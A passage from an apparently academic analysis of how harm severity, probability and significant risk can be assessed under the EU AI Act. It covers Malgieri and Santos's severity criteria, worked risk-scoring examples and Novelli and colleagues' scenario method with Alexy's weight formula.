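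These factors overlap with those in Article 7 but add duration and accumulation, which can change the result. Suppose a companion app manipulates a lonely pensioner into buying a €10 virtual gift every day. No single purchase does much damage, but the total after a year is €3,650, which may be more than the pensioner can afford. An assessor who examined one purchase at a time would miss the harm. The list is partly circular, because it includes severity among the factors that make a harm significant.

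By contrast, the 2026 ban on non-consensual intimate imagery is based on the kind of content a system generates, so nobody has to show that a fake nude caused significant harm.

### Malgieri and Santos's criteria

*Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, by Malgieri and Santos (2025), is the most detailed attempt so far to say what severity consists of. One of their main complaints is that existing assessment models define severity circularly, using words such as "gravity", "intensity" and "magnitude" that are little more than synonyms for it.

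They first distinguish four terms. An *infringement* is a breach of a specific rule that protects a right, such as a provision of the GDPR. An *interference* is any effect on a right, from trivial to extreme. A *violation* is an interference that a court would find unacceptable, and it either exists or does not. *Harm* is a more tangible consequence, such as lost income or illness. They use privacy to illustrate degrees of interference. Staring at someone in a crowd is a slight interference, filming them there is worse, filming them in their living room is worse still, and filming them on the toilet is among the worst imaginable. All of these can be ranked by severity, though only some are violations.

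To judge how serious a harm is, Malgieri and Santos propose that an assessor examine the infringement, how people perceive it, and how it affects their lives.

**Objective parameters.** The law sometimes indicates how serious an infringement is. The GDPR, for instance, sets a maximum fine of €10 million for breaching some organisational duties and €20 million for breaching its basic principles or people's data rights, with higher limits for large companies. An infringement is also more serious if the offender owed the person a special duty of care, as an employer, school, hospital or public office does. The assessor then considers how long the infringement lasted or how often it recurred, how many people and places it could reach, whether it is reversible, and how many rules it broke.

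The AI Act uses punishment as a measure of seriousness in at least one place. The police may use real-time facial recognition to find a suspect only if the offence is on a set list and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. But punishment is a rough indicator, because fines also reflect deterrence and blame, as Malgieri and Santos acknowledge. The number of broken rules can also mislead. For example, a company that fails to tell people they can withdraw their consent infringes at least four provisions of the GDPR, all of which protect the same interest.

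**Perception.** The assessor asks how society, the affected group and the affected individuals regard the infringement. The European Court of Human Rights also considers the applicant's perception when it judges how serious a violation is. An assessor can ask the affected person after an infringement, but before a system is in use, the assessor has to rely on substitutes such as surveys, user tests and consultation with representatives of the people likely to be affected.

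People may also be unaware that anything has happened to them. Malgieri and Santos cite an example from the Danish Institute for Human Rights, in which a platform's users feel safe because it promises to anonymise their data. The anonymisation is flawed, however, and others can identify them. The institute advises taking people's perceptions into account without treating them as decisive.

**Real-life adverse effects** are changes in people's lives, including lost money, opportunities and time, such as the time spent putting things right. Judging them also involves considering how many people are affected and how far they can restore their earlier situation. Malgieri and Santos also include well-being, which they define as physical health, mental integrity, life opportunities and social standing. An effect can reach people who never used the system, as when hate speech on a platform endangers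 members of a group who have no account there.

Reversibility is assessed twice in the scheme, and the two answers can differ. Malgieri and Santos think that a discriminatory refusal to hire someone may be an irreversible infringement, even if the person soon finds an equally good job. Assessing reversibility twice comes closer to what most people would say about such a case than a single score would.

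The assessor rates each parameter as low, medium or high and then considers the interference as a whole. Malgieri and Santos call the parameters "cumulative and additive", but they also say that severity is not a straightforward calculation. They give no rule for cases where the ratings conflict, so two careful assessors could give every parameter the same rating and still disagree about how severe the interference is overall.

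A more basic problem is that the method starts with an infringement. Under Malgieri and Santos's definitions, a risk to a right exists where somebody might break a clear rule in legislation or case law. Suppose a careers chatbot gives lawful but needlessly discouraging advice, and many disabled jobseekers stop applying for work as a result. There may be no infringement to rate, but the jobseekers have still lost opportunities, and the definition of risk in Article 3(2) does not require the harm to be unlawful. An assessor could still use the parameters for perception and real-life effects here.

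*Click, Branch, Audit* (2026), a toolkit for assessing very large online platforms and search engines under the EU's Digital Services Act, builds on the scheme by turning its three sets of parameters into a decision tree.

### Why severity comes before probability

Malgieri and Santos deal with severity and largely leave probability aside, for two reasons. First, an assessor has to know what the harm is before estimating how likely it is. Second, they think likelihood is easier to quantify once severity is settled, because it rests on the mathematics of probability and the literature on it is more precise.

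The logical reason is sound, but it requires the assessor only to identify the harm first, not to grade it first. The practical reason is weaker because precise mathematics does not provide data, and Gasiola and colleagues point out that some harms are too rare, too new or too costly to trace for anyone to estimate their probability well. Whether severity should also count for more than probability in the final result is a separate question that depends on the rule for combining them.

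### Whether anyone can measure harm to a right

In a 2022 paper on EU data protection law, Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave object to treating rights as quantities. As Malgieri and Santos report their argument, fundamental rights mark moral boundaries that protect human dignity and are not tangible objects or natural phenomena. Crossing such a boundary is wrong even if nobody loses anything. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt similarly points out that the Court of Justice can find a violation without proof of harm. If someone reads your diary and you never find out, they have still wronged you, but it is hard to say how much harm they have caused.

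Malgieri and Santos interpret Yeung and Bygrave's alternative as treating risk to a right as uncertainty about the law. When a technology is new, it may not yet be clear whether a practice violates a right, and the sensible response is to be more careful the closer the practice comes to clear violations. Malgieri and Santos reply that this gives an assessor no concrete way to judge how close a practice is.

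Parts of the AI Act fit the objection fairly well. Under Article 3's definition of a "serious incident", harm to people's health, property or the environment must be serious, but for fundamental rights any infringement of the EU law obligations that protect them is enough. Recital 46, however, does assume degrees, because it says that the high-risk category should cover only systems with a "significant harmful impact" on health, safety and fundamental rights.

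The Commission accepted a limited version of the objection in its 2021 impact assessment. Gasiola and colleagues report that it said it could not quantify the impact on fundamental rights, at least not in monetary terms. Money is useful as a common unit, but it suits some rights much better than others. An assessor can put a price on damaged property but has no obvious way to price being unable to criticise the government.

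Courts sometimes award money for interference with a right. In *Bindl v Commission*, the EU's General Court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred to a third country. Such awards don't measure the value of a right, because damages compensate one claimant for a loss. If a million people suffered the same transfer and only one sued, the award would still be €400. The Court of Justice has also held, in data protection cases, that physical injury is not by its nature more serious than non-material damage, and that even fear of future misuse of one's data can count as damage.

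Malgieri and Santos's main reply is that European courts already grade interferences. Under the principle of proportionality, a more serious interference needs a more important justification, so a court has to decide how serious the interference is. In *Tele2 Sverige*, the Court of Justice found the interference caused by a law requiring the retention of traffic and location data so serious that, in the field of crime, only the fight against serious crime could justify it. In *La Quadrature du Net*, it referred to "measuring the seriousness of the interference". Yeung and Bygrave seem to accept such comparisons too, since they give the example that reading one private letter is a smaller intrusion than reading five years of someone's diaries.

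I would not push the reply as far as

Gasiola and colleagues suggest that an observer could work out how courts weigh different rights by collecting many decisions in which one right prevailed over another. But the outcome of a case also depends on the justification for the interference. A court might allow the police to search a murder suspect's home but forbid a company to track the same person's shopping for advertising, even though the search is the more serious interference. What courts say about the seriousness of an interference is therefore better evidence of it than which right prevailed.

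The evidence for ranking harms is also stronger within a single right than between rights. The European Court of Human Rights has described the right to life and the prohibition of torture as the Convention's most fundamental provisions. But the Convention does not explicitly rank rights, and Malgieri and Santos warn against inferring, for instance, that non-discrimination matters least because it comes last in the list. The case law supports ranking clear cases of interference with privacy, but it is much less useful for comparing a moderate intrusion on privacy with a moderate restriction of speech.

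### What a ranking does not allow

An ordinal scale ranks harms without measuring how far apart they are. For example, Leslie, Burr, Aitken and colleagues (2022), in *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework*, call a harm "critical" if it degrades people's dignity, autonomy or integrity in a significant and enduring way, and "serious" if the degradation is temporary. A critical harm is worse than a serious one, but the scale gives no way to tell whether it is twice or fifty times as bad.

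Many assessors nevertheless give the levels numbers and calculate with them. Suppose system A has a 10 per cent probability of causing a very severe harm, and system B has a 30 per cent probability of causing a medium one. One assessor numbers the four levels (low, medium, high and very high) 1, 2, 3 and 4. Another uses 1, 2, 4 and 8, a geometric scale like those proposed in some of the studies that Gasiola and colleagues cite.

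| System | Severity | Probability | Result with 1, 2, 3, 4 | Result with 1, 2, 4, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very high | 10% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| B | Medium | 30% | 0.6 | 0.6 |

B is riskier under one numbering and A under the other, although both assessors agree on the order of the harms and on the probabilities. The results differ only because the assessors spaced their numbers differently, and an ordinal scale doesn't specify the spacing.

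Averaging has the same defect. A scoring matrix that MediaLaws (2025) published for a system called LoanLens scores each Charter right for intensity and for effort of remediation, then averages the two scores to get severity. Human dignity scores 10 and 2, so its severity is 6. If another right scored 7 and 4, its severity would be 5.5. But if the designers had kept the levels of effort in the same order and changed that 4 to a 6, leaving the 2 as it was, the second right's severity would be 6.5, higher than dignity's. The average would be meaningful if equal steps in the scores represented equal differences in harm, but somebody would have to show that they do.

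Gasiola and colleagues are more optimistic. They note that much of economics treats people's rankings as resting on underlying values, and suggest that rankings combined with a coarse scale can help to quantify severity. Economists can work out how far apart those values are, as well as their order, but they usually need to know how people choose between gambles, such as whether someone would accept a 10 per cent chance of losing their home rather than lose a month's benefits for certain. Court judgments seldom contain such comparisons.

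An assessor can still use an ordinal scale to identify the worst of several harms, or to check whether a design change has moved a harm to a lower level. The scale works particularly well for setting priorities, which is the role severity has in the United Nations' guiding principles on business and human rights. The commentary to those principles, as Leslie and colleagues quote it, says that severity "is not an absolute concept in this context" but is relative to a company's other impacts.

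Under Article 6(3), a provider must judge whether its system's harms are significant, and ranking them by severity does not settle this. Even if the ranking is correct, someone has to choose the level at which a harm becomes significant. Annex III could serve as a rough reference point, because legislators have already decided that the uses it lists are serious enough to regulate by default. A provider could then ask whether the harm its system might do is comparable to the harm that led legislators to list the use.

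### A wrongly refused benefit

Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to recommend who qualifies for a disability allowance of €600 a month, regardless of income. The system misreads the medical reports of two claimants, Ines and Karl, and an official accepts its recommendation to refuse both. Four months later they win their appeals, and the office pays each the missing €2,400.

Ines lives with a partner who earns a good salary. Karl lives alone with his daughter, has no savings and reads the official language poorly. He falls behind on the rent, they lose their flat in the third month, and his daughter has to change schools.

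| Factor | Ines | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| Infringement and duration | Wrongful refusal by a public office, lasting four months | The same |
| Money | €2,400 withheld, then repaid | The same, plus debts and moving costs |
| Dependence on the outcome | Low, because the household has other income | High, because the allowance pays the rent |
| Power and vulnerability | Understands the decision and appeals by herself | Needs an advice centre to explain it and to appeal |
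| Reversibility of the effects | The repayment largely restores her position | The repayment does not bring back the flat or the school place |
| Perception | Furious, and feels that the office called her a liar | Assumes at first that the office must be right |
| Well-being | Some stress | Loss of a home, and disruption for a child |

The objective parameters barely distinguish the two cases, since the office broke the same rules for the same length of time. The €2,400 does not distinguish them either. The cases differ in dependence, vulnerability and the effects on daily life. *Recital 48* of the AI Act is another reason to take Karl's case seriously, because it highlights children's specific rights and vulnerabilities. Factor (i) of Article 7(2) does not separate the cases, because neither refusal counts as easily reversible under it.

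Karl's harm is at least as bad as Ines's on every factor except perception, where hers is worse because she resents the decision more. An assessor who sets perception aside can therefore rank Karl's harm higher without weighting the factors. Few people would conclude that Ines suffered the greater harm, which is a good reason to follow the Danish institute's advice. On Leslie and colleagues' scale, Karl's harm might be critical if its effects last, while Ines's is serious at most.

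The provider has to make its assessment before it has heard of Karl or Ines. This system would be high-risk in any case, because it profiles claimants, but the provider must still judge under Article 9 whether the residual risk is acceptable. It cannot average Karl's rating with Ines's, for the reasons given above. It could rate the harm separately for claimants who have no other income, and ask the benefits office how many there are. If there are many, it would be sensible to have a doctor check every recommended refusal before the office stops or withholds a payment.

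## Combining probability and severity into a level of risk

If the provider of the disability-allowance system rates a wrongful refusal as very severe for someone like Karl, it still has to estimate how often such refusals happen and combine the two judgements to determine the system's level of risk. The AI Act's definition of risk gives little help, because assessors can interpret both "probability" and "combination" in ways that put the same system in different classes.

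### What the probability refers to

Gasiola and colleagues use a weather forecast to show that the same percentage can refer to different events. A 40 per cent chance of rain may mean that it rained at some point on 40 per cent of similar days in the past. It may also mean that the forecaster expects rain over 40 per cent of the region, or for 40 per cent of the day, in which case some rain is almost certain.

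Suppose the benefits system makes 200,000 decisions a year, ten for each of 20,000 claimants, and each decision has a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming the claimant. The expected number of harms in a year is 200,000 × 0.0001, or 20. If the errors are independent of each other, the chance of a year without any harm is 0.9999 to the power of 200,000, which is about 1 in 500 million.

| Event | Probability |
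|---|---|
| A given decision harms the claimant | 0.01% |
| A given claimant suffers harm at least once in the year | About 0.1% |
| At least one claimant suffers harm in the year | Above 99.9999% |

The expected number of 20 holds whether or not the errors are independent, but the last two rows of the table can change if they are not. If the system always misreads the reports of one particular clinic, the 20 errors might all fall on two claimants, ten each. A claimant's chance of being harmed would then be 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, but the harm would be ten wrong decisions in a row, which is far worse than one, so an assessor who had rated the severity of a single wrong decision would have to rate it again. Errors can also cluster in time. A faulty software update might cause 200 harms in one year out of ten and none in the other nine. The average is still 20 a year, but the chance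 of any harm in a given year is only 10 per cent.

For a widely used system, the yearly probability of harm is of little use by itself. Even if only 1 decision in 50,000 caused harm, the probability of at least one harm in 200,000 independent decisions would be 98 per cent, so nearly every popular product would look dangerous. The probability of harm from a single decision, by contrast, can make a harmful system look safe. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media, where each post may affect a user's mental health very slightly and the effects add up over thousands of posts. They recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations.

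For the Article 6(3) exemption, the best starting point is probably each person's chance of being harmed over a realistic period of use, because the article protects the rights of natural persons. The provider can also give the expected number of people harmed, but it should not count the size of the user base twice. Under Article 7, the number of people affected is part of the extent of the harm, so an assessor who uses the yearly probability and also raises the severity rating because the system has many users has counted the user base in both probability and severity.

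### What 300 clean tests can establish

Before launch, the provider has no year of use to examine, but it can test the system on past cases. Suppose it tests 300 cases and finds no harmful errors. If the true rate of harmful errors were 1 per cent, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent, and higher rates would make that chance even smaller. The provider can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 1 per cent.

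When no test case produces harm, dividing three by the number of cases gives roughly the highest rate of harm consistent with the results at 95 per cent confidence. After 300 such cases, that rate is 1 per cent, which is weak assurance for a system that makes 200,000 decisions a year, because it would mean 2,000 harms. To support a rate of 1 in 10,000, the provider would need about 30,000 cases without harm. The cases would also have to be a random sample of those the system will handle, because the provider would learn little about claimants with rare conditions from 300 ordinary files.

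Gasiola and colleagues describe several ways to turn such results into a probability. A frequentist, who treats probability as the frequency of an event, may conclude that a harm that has never occurred in the data has a probability of zero. A Bayesian starts with a prior, an estimate made before seeing the data, and adjusts it. A cautious assessor can use the upper end of the range that the data allow, and an optimistic one the lower end. Applied to the 300 clean tests, these approaches give very different forecasts:

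| Estimate | Rate of harm | Expected harms in 200,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0 | 0 |
| Bayesian, with a prior equivalent to one harm in 10,000 earlier cases | 0.0097% | 19 |
| Bayesian, with a prior that treats every rate as equally likely | 0.33% | 662 |
| Upper bound at 95% confidence | About 1% | About 2,000 |

The two Bayesian estimates differ by a factor of more than 30, although both use the same tests. With so little data, the prior largely determines the result. A provider that uses the lower estimate should therefore be able to show that the 10,000 earlier cases resemble its own.

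Gasiola and colleagues somewhat caricature the frequentist, because the upper bound also comes from frequentist statistics. They are really criticising the practice of reporting only the observed frequency, which gives providers a reason to test as little as possible. The upper bound gives them a reason to test more, because each further test without a failure lowers it. It is harder on small companies, which may have a safe product but cannot afford 30,000 tests.

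More testing reduces epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance of the true rate, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which is the chance that remains even when the rate is known, as with a fair die. The Act's definition of risk uses the word "probability" without specifying how an assessor should treat ignorance about it. For severe harms, the upper bound on the rate seems the better choice, because an underestimate would harm the claimants much more than an overestimate would harm the provider.

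### Expected risk, severity-first and probability-first

The most familiar way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them and add up the results for all the possible harms. Gasiola and colleagues call this expected risk and write it as:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here E is a possible event, P(E) is its probability, s(E) is the severity of the harm it would cause, and Σ means the sum over all such events. A system is high-risk if the total exceeds a threshold.

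Gasiola and colleagues point out that under this rule, an extreme harm can add almost nothing to the total if its probability is low enough. They describe two alternatives that start with a single component. Under a severity-first rule, a regulator sets aside every system whose possible harm falls below a cut-off and spends money on estimating probability only for the rest. Under a probability-first rule, the regulator sets aside systems whose probability of harm falls below a cut-off and estimates severity only for those that remain.

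Suppose system A has a 0.2 probability of sending jobseekers to the wrong appointments, a harm with severity 5, and system B has a 0.0001 probability of cutting off a family's only income, a harm with severity 1,000.

| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected risk | 0.2 × 5 = 1 | 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1 |
| Severity-first, with a cut-off of 100 | Set aside | Examined further |
| Probability-first, with a cut-off of 0.01 | Examined further | Set aside |

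A's expected risk is ten times B's, but that figure assumes B's harm is exactly 200 times as bad as A's, which an assessor cannot establish from a ranking of harms. The severity-first rule only requires the assessor to know that B's harm is above the cut-off and A's is below it, so it works with the coarse scales that assessors have.

The comparison also relies on B's probability of 0.0001, which would take about 30,000 clean tests to support. After 300 clean tests, a cautious assessor would use 0.01 instead, and B's expected risk would be 10, ten times A's.

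Gasiola and colleagues stress that the order of the steps matters, because a severity-first rule and a probability-first rule class different systems as high-risk. However, the order makes no difference if a system must pass fixed cut-offs for both severity and probability. It does matter if the second step is an expected-risk threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a severity-first regulator would exclude A at the first step, then calculate an expected risk of 0.1 for B and exclude it too. Neither system would be classed as high-risk, even though the regulator had examined B's severe but unlikely harm.

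To catch B, the regulator has to set a lower acceptable probability for severe harms than an expected-risk threshold does. An ordinary expected-risk threshold already satisfies the philosopher Huw Price's (2023) rule of thumb from safety engineering that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. At a threshold of 0.5, a harm of severity 5 is acceptable up to a probability of 0.1, and one of severity 1,000 only up to 0.0005. A regulator who wants more protection than such a threshold gives must lower the acceptable probability faster than severity rises, and must justify how much faster.

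A severity-first rule can also miss frequent minor harms. If A serves 100,000 jobseekers, about 20,000 of them suffer the minor harm, but nobody would estimate that number because the rule excludes A at the start. An assessor can partly correct for this by rating each person's accumulated harm, as with the pensioner who buys a €10 virtual gift every day. That does not help if each of the 20,000 is harmed only once.

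### Balancing risk against purpose and cost

None of these rules accounts for the system's benefits or the cost of regulating it. Gasiola and colleagues think the AI Act accounts for both, and they propose a two-step balancing analysis.

In the first step, the assessor weighs the potential harm to people's rights against the purpose of the system. For example, Article 5 bans emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons. The interference with the worker is just as serious when the purpose is medical, but that purpose justifies treating the system as high-risk instead of banning it. In the second step, the assessor compares the remaining risk with the burden of regulation. The law can avoid a risk by banning the system, reduce it by imposing requirements, or accept it.

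Four quantities go into the balance:

- the expected risk without regulation
- the benefits of the intended purpose
- the amount by which regulation would reduce the risk
- the cost of regulation to providers, deployers and regulators

The assessor then chooses the lowest risk class that keeps the "balanced risk" at or below an acceptable level. Gasiola and colleagues do not give a formula for the balanced risk or a value for the acceptable level. The cost of compliance is also hard to weigh against the harm to a claimant's dignity, because only the cost is measured in euros.

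This is a plausible account of how the legislators divided AI systems into classes, and of how the Commission decides whether to add a use to Annex III, since Article 7 requires it to consider benefits. It fits a provider's decision under Article 6(3) much less well. The test there is whether the system poses a significant risk of harm, and the article does not mention benefits or compliance costs. If a provider could subtract the cost of compliance from the risk, the expense of a requirement would become a reason not to apply it.

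### Does the Act put severity first?

Gasiola and colleagues conclude that the Act combines balancing with a severity-first approach. Their main evidence is that Article 5 bans some practices, such as police use of real-time facial recognition and other remote biometric identification in public places, without mentioning probability. If the legislators had relied on expected risk alone, a very severe but very unlikely harm would count as a mild risk. Where Article 5 does refer to probability, as in the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people, they treat it as a secondary check after severity. They find the same order in the high-risk rules. Annex III lists only uses with severe potential effects, and Article 6(3) may then exempt a listed system if it is unlikely to interfere with people's rights.

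The biometric ban is weak evidence for a severity-first approach. A camera network that compares every passing face with a watchlist interferes with the privacy of everyone who walks by, so the probability of interference is close to 1. The legislators may have left probability out because they had no need to estimate it. To support severity-first over expected risk, the Act would have to ban something whose harm is severe but unlikely. The exceptions to the ban, such as searching for missing persons, depend on the purpose of the search and not on any change in severity, so they support balancing more than severity-first.

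The bans on manipulation and exploitation only partly fit a severity-first approach. Both require that the system causes significant harm or is "reasonably likely" to do so. This wording resembles a pair of cut-offs, one for severity and one for probability, that can be applied in either order. A harm must meet both, so greater severity does not make up for lower probability, or the reverse. A manipulative chatbot with a 1 in 10,000 chance of driving a user to suicide might fall outside the ban, because such a low probability is hard to call reasonably likely. A regulator that put severity first would want to ban that chatbot.

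The Commission's draft guidelines on Article 6(3) do not ask providers to estimate probability, although the provision seems a better fit for combining probability with severity. The legislators selected severe uses for Annex III, and the provider of a listed system then considers whether its own product is an exception. The four conditions for an exception concern the kind of task the system performs. Under the draft, a safety component for a water supply stays high-risk however unlikely it is to fail. A provider also cannot exempt a system simply by requiring human involvement, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) emphasises, even though a competent reviewer makes harm less likely.

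In the general principles section of its draft guidelines, the European Commission describes the high-risk category as limited to systems with a "significant risk of harm" to health and safety, or with an "adverse impact" on fundamental rights. Read literally, this applies "significant" to health and safety but not to rights. Article 6(3) applies it to all three, and the article prevails over the guidelines.

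It is therefore fair to say that the legislators put severity first when they built the list, and it is sensible for an assessor to do the same. But a provider cannot tell from this order how unlikely a severe harm has to be before the risk stops being significant.

### Building a risk scenario

Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024) offer a more complete method in *AI Risk Assessment*, written while the Act was still in draft. They object that the Act sorts systems by broad area of use, when the same system may be dangerous in one setting and harmless in another. They therefore propose assessing scenarios, meaning concrete situations in which somebody uses the system.

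They borrow the structure from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses research on the climate, analyses risk in terms of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Later researchers added response. A flood is a hazard, for instance, and the houses on the river bank are exposed to it. Poorly built houses are more vulnerable, and a flood barrier is a response. Novelli and colleagues apply these four determinants to a system that predicts whether a defendant in a criminal trial will reoffend:

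| Determinant | Meaning | Examples for the reoffending system |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Sources of possible harm | Outdated or incomplete training data, and workings that nobody can inspect |
| Exposure | People, rights and values that the hazard could affect | Defendants, equality, and the right to a defence |
| Vulnerability | Circumstances that make harm more likely or worse | Poverty, ethnicity, and judges and lawyers who do not understand the data |
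| Response | Existing measures against the risk | Data-quality rules, human oversight, and a ban on using postcodes as an indicator |

Each determinant has several drivers, such as poor training data under hazard, and the assessor has to consider how they interact. Drivers may add to each other, they may compound, as when biased data are more harmful because nobody can inspect the system and find the bias, or one may trigger another. An assessor who rates each driver separately will miss the second and third kinds of interaction. Novelli and colleagues also include risks from outside the system, such as unclear liability law, and risks that regulation creates, such as the loss of a useful product after a ban.

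The hazard and response drivers together determine the likelihood of harm. The hazard, the exposed interests and the vulnerabilities determine its severity. The assessor then looks up the risk class in a matrix:

| Severity | Likelihood 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Limited | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Serious | Minimal | High | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
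| Moderate | Minimal | Limited | High | High | High |
| Light | Minimal | Minimal | Limited | High | High |
| Negligible | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Limited | Limited |

Even without the matrix, a provider can use the four determinants to see where it could intervene. In the disability-allowance case, the hazard is a misread medical report. Karl's income and right to social assistance are exposed, and he is vulnerable because he has no savings. One response is to have a doctor check every recommended refusal, which makes a wrongful refusal less likely. Another is a rule that payments continue during an appeal, which makes a wrongful refusal less severe. Novelli and colleagues link response only to likelihood, so their scheme has no obvious place for the payment rule.

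A more serious problem is that the matrix's first column covers every probability of harm from zero to almost 20 per cent. A system with a 19 per cent chance of causing a major harm is therefore rated only a limited risk, the same as one with a 1 in a million chance. Most AI products that a company would be willing to sell probably have error rates that fall in this column.

The level of risk also depends heavily on which event is assessed. The system that makes 200,000 decisions a year has a 0.01 per cent probability of causing harm in any one decision, but an almost 100 per cent probability of causing at least one harm in the year. If each harm is serious, the first probability makes the system a minimal risk and the second makes it an unacceptable one. Novelli and colleagues refer to "the likelihood of the event" without fixing the period or the number of people, so the matrix permits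 both ratings.

### Alexy's weight formula

The class from the matrix is only provisional. Novelli and colleagues then test whether it strikes a proportionate balance between the interests involved, using the work of Robert Alexy, a German legal theorist. Alexy breaks the principle of proportionality into three requirements. A measure that interferes with one principle must actually promote another (suitability). No equally effective measure may interfere less (necessity). Finally, the greater the damage to one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. The weight formula expresses this last requirement as a ratio. In Novelli and colleagues' simplified version, it is:

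Wxy = (Ix × Wx) / (Cy × Wy)

The letter x stands for the principle the AI system serves, such as public safety, and y for the competing right the system endangers, such as privacy.

- **Ix** is the degree to which the rules for a given risk class interfere with principle x. A ban interferes most, so it scores 16. High-risk requirements score 4, limited-risk duties 2 and minimal risk 1.
- **Wx** is the abstract weight of principle x, meaning its general importance apart from the case.
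- **Cy** is the concrete importance of protecting right y in this scenario. It depends on the hazards, vulnerabilities and responses identified earlier, and scores 16 if it is major, 4 if severe, 2 if moderate and 1 if light.
- **Wy** is the abstract weight of right y.
- **Wxy** is the result, the concrete weight of principle x relative to right y.

Ix measures the harm that regulation does to the AI system's purpose, not the harm that the system does. The danger to people's rights enters the formula through Cy, in the denominator. A result above 1 means that the system's purpose outweighs the endangered right, and a result below 1 means the opposite.

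Novelli and colleagues treat results from 1 to 4 as proportionate. They regard the rules as too soft if the result is below 1 and too strict if it is above 4. The range extends above 1 because they draw on a British safety principle that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable". This principle allows the burden of a safety measure to exceed its benefit, as long as the burden is not grossly disproportionate.

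They compute one case in full, the reoffending system. The draft of the Act they used banned such systems, so Ix is 16. They assign a value of 4 each to the abstract weight of public safety, the weight of the principle of criminal culpability, and the concrete importance of protecting culpability. The result is (16 × 4) / (4 × 4) = 4, which is just inside the range, and they conclude that the ban is appropriate.

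They do not try the other classes with the same numbers, but it is easy to do:

| Risk class tested | Ix | Result | Within the range of 1 to 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable (ban) | 16 | 4 | Yes |
| High | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| Limited | 2 | 0.5 | No, too soft |
| Minimal | 1 | 0.25 | No, too soft |

The formula rules out only the two lightest classes. It allows both a ban and ordinary high-risk regulation, which would affect the company and the defendants very differently. The requirement of necessity might help to choose between them, but Novelli and colleagues do not apply it to the case. The final Act bans predictions of offending based solely on profiling or personality traits, and treats other listed tools for assessing the risk of offending as high-risk.

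### Using the method to judge significance

Novelli and colleagues suggest three uses for their method. The Commission could use it to implement the Act, with risk classes that vary by scenario. Companies could use it for the risk management that Article 9 requires, which Schuett (2022), in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, describes as a backstop for risks that the other requirements leave in place. Companies could also use it to show that a listed system does not pose a significant risk.

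For that last purpose, the company would describe the real setting in which the system operates, identify the drivers of each determinant, and derive a likelihood and a severity. It would then look up the risk class in the matrix and use the weight formula to check that the class is proportionate. If the result was limited or minimal risk, the company would presumably argue that the risk is not significant and that the high-risk duties should not apply. Novelli and colleagues do not define significance by a particular matrix cell or formula result. They even suggest extending this review to systems that the Act bans.

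Novelli and colleagues used a five-factor definition of significant risk that the final Act omits. They also expected deployers to argue that a system was not high-risk, which is now the provider's task. Under the Commission's reading of Article 6(3), an exemption depends on whether the system meets at least one of four conditions, so a favourable score does not change the result. The method would matter more if the Court of Justice decided that a provider must also show that no significant risk remains. The description of the scenario would then be more useful than the final number, because an authority could check each driver of risk against the facts.

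AI4People's *The AI Act mitigation initiative* is based on the paper and also presents evaluating significance as a way for deployers to reduce their regulatory burden.

### Are the numbers worth having?

A critic could object that the weight formula is falsely precise, since it assigns a 4 to the abstract weight of criminal culpability, which nobody has measured. Novelli and colleagues accept that nobody can assign binding values to rights in advance, and that attempts to establish a strict hierarchy among EU rights have failed. They say the numbers are there for clarity and that an assessor can also compare options without them. For example, if one risk class is better for some of the interests involved and worse for none, it is preferable whatever the weights. This is a good reply for easy cases, but in hard cases each option is better for one interest and worse for another, so the choice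 depends on the weights.

Small changes in the weights can reverse the result. If the importance of protecting culpability in the reoffending case is moderate instead of severe, Cy falls from 4 to 2 and the result for a ban rises from 4 to 8. The ban is then disproportionate, and the classes within the range are high risk (2) and limited risk (1). Whether a product is legal could therefore depend on whether an assessor chooses "severe" or "moderate". The scale is also arbitrary in places. It jumps from 4 to 16, and one of Novelli and colleagues' illustrations uses an 8, which is not on it. They concede in a note on the matrix that someone else might class a moderate harm with a likelihood of 20 to 40 per cent as high-risk instead of limited.

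They propose taking some of the choices away from companies. The Commission, perhaps through its AI Office, would set the abstract weights and the main drivers for each area of use, and national authorities would apply them to particular cases. This would make it harder for a provider to choose weights that suit it. It would not settle the value of Cy, which depends on the scenario and which reversed the result above when it was changed. An assessor could at least repeat the calculation with the neighbouring values and report whether the class changes. If it does, the result depends on which value the assessor chose.

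For simplicity, Novelli and colleagues leave out a variable in Alexy's full formula for how reliable the premises are. This is a drawback here because an assessor with 300 clean tests and one with 30,000 could enter the same numbers and get the same result, although the second knows far more about the system.

The most fundamental objection is that the method lets benefits offset rights. If a fraud detector saved a government billions, the formula would give its purpose great weight and set that against the harm to the families it wrongly accused. The ratio leaves out that the government gets the benefit and the families bear the harm. Mantelero (2025), in *The AI Act*, sees the same tension in the Act as a whole. He describes the Act as a compromise between protecting fundamental rights and securing the expected benefits of AI, and criticises a primarily risk-based approach.

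Defenders of balancing can reply that European courts routinely balance rights. Article 52 of the Charter allows the law to limit most Charter rights if the limits are proportionate and respect the essence of the right. Gasiola and colleagues include a similar safeguard. They hold that harm to the recognised core of a right always outweighs the system's purpose, although a very low probability of harm might still justify regulating the system instead of banning it. Novelli and colleagues' formula has no such safeguard, because a large enough numerator can outweigh any right. They rely instead on the Court of Justice to protect the core of fundamental rights. A court also hears both sides when it balances rights, whereas a provider would be weighing its own product's benefits against the rights of people who are not present.

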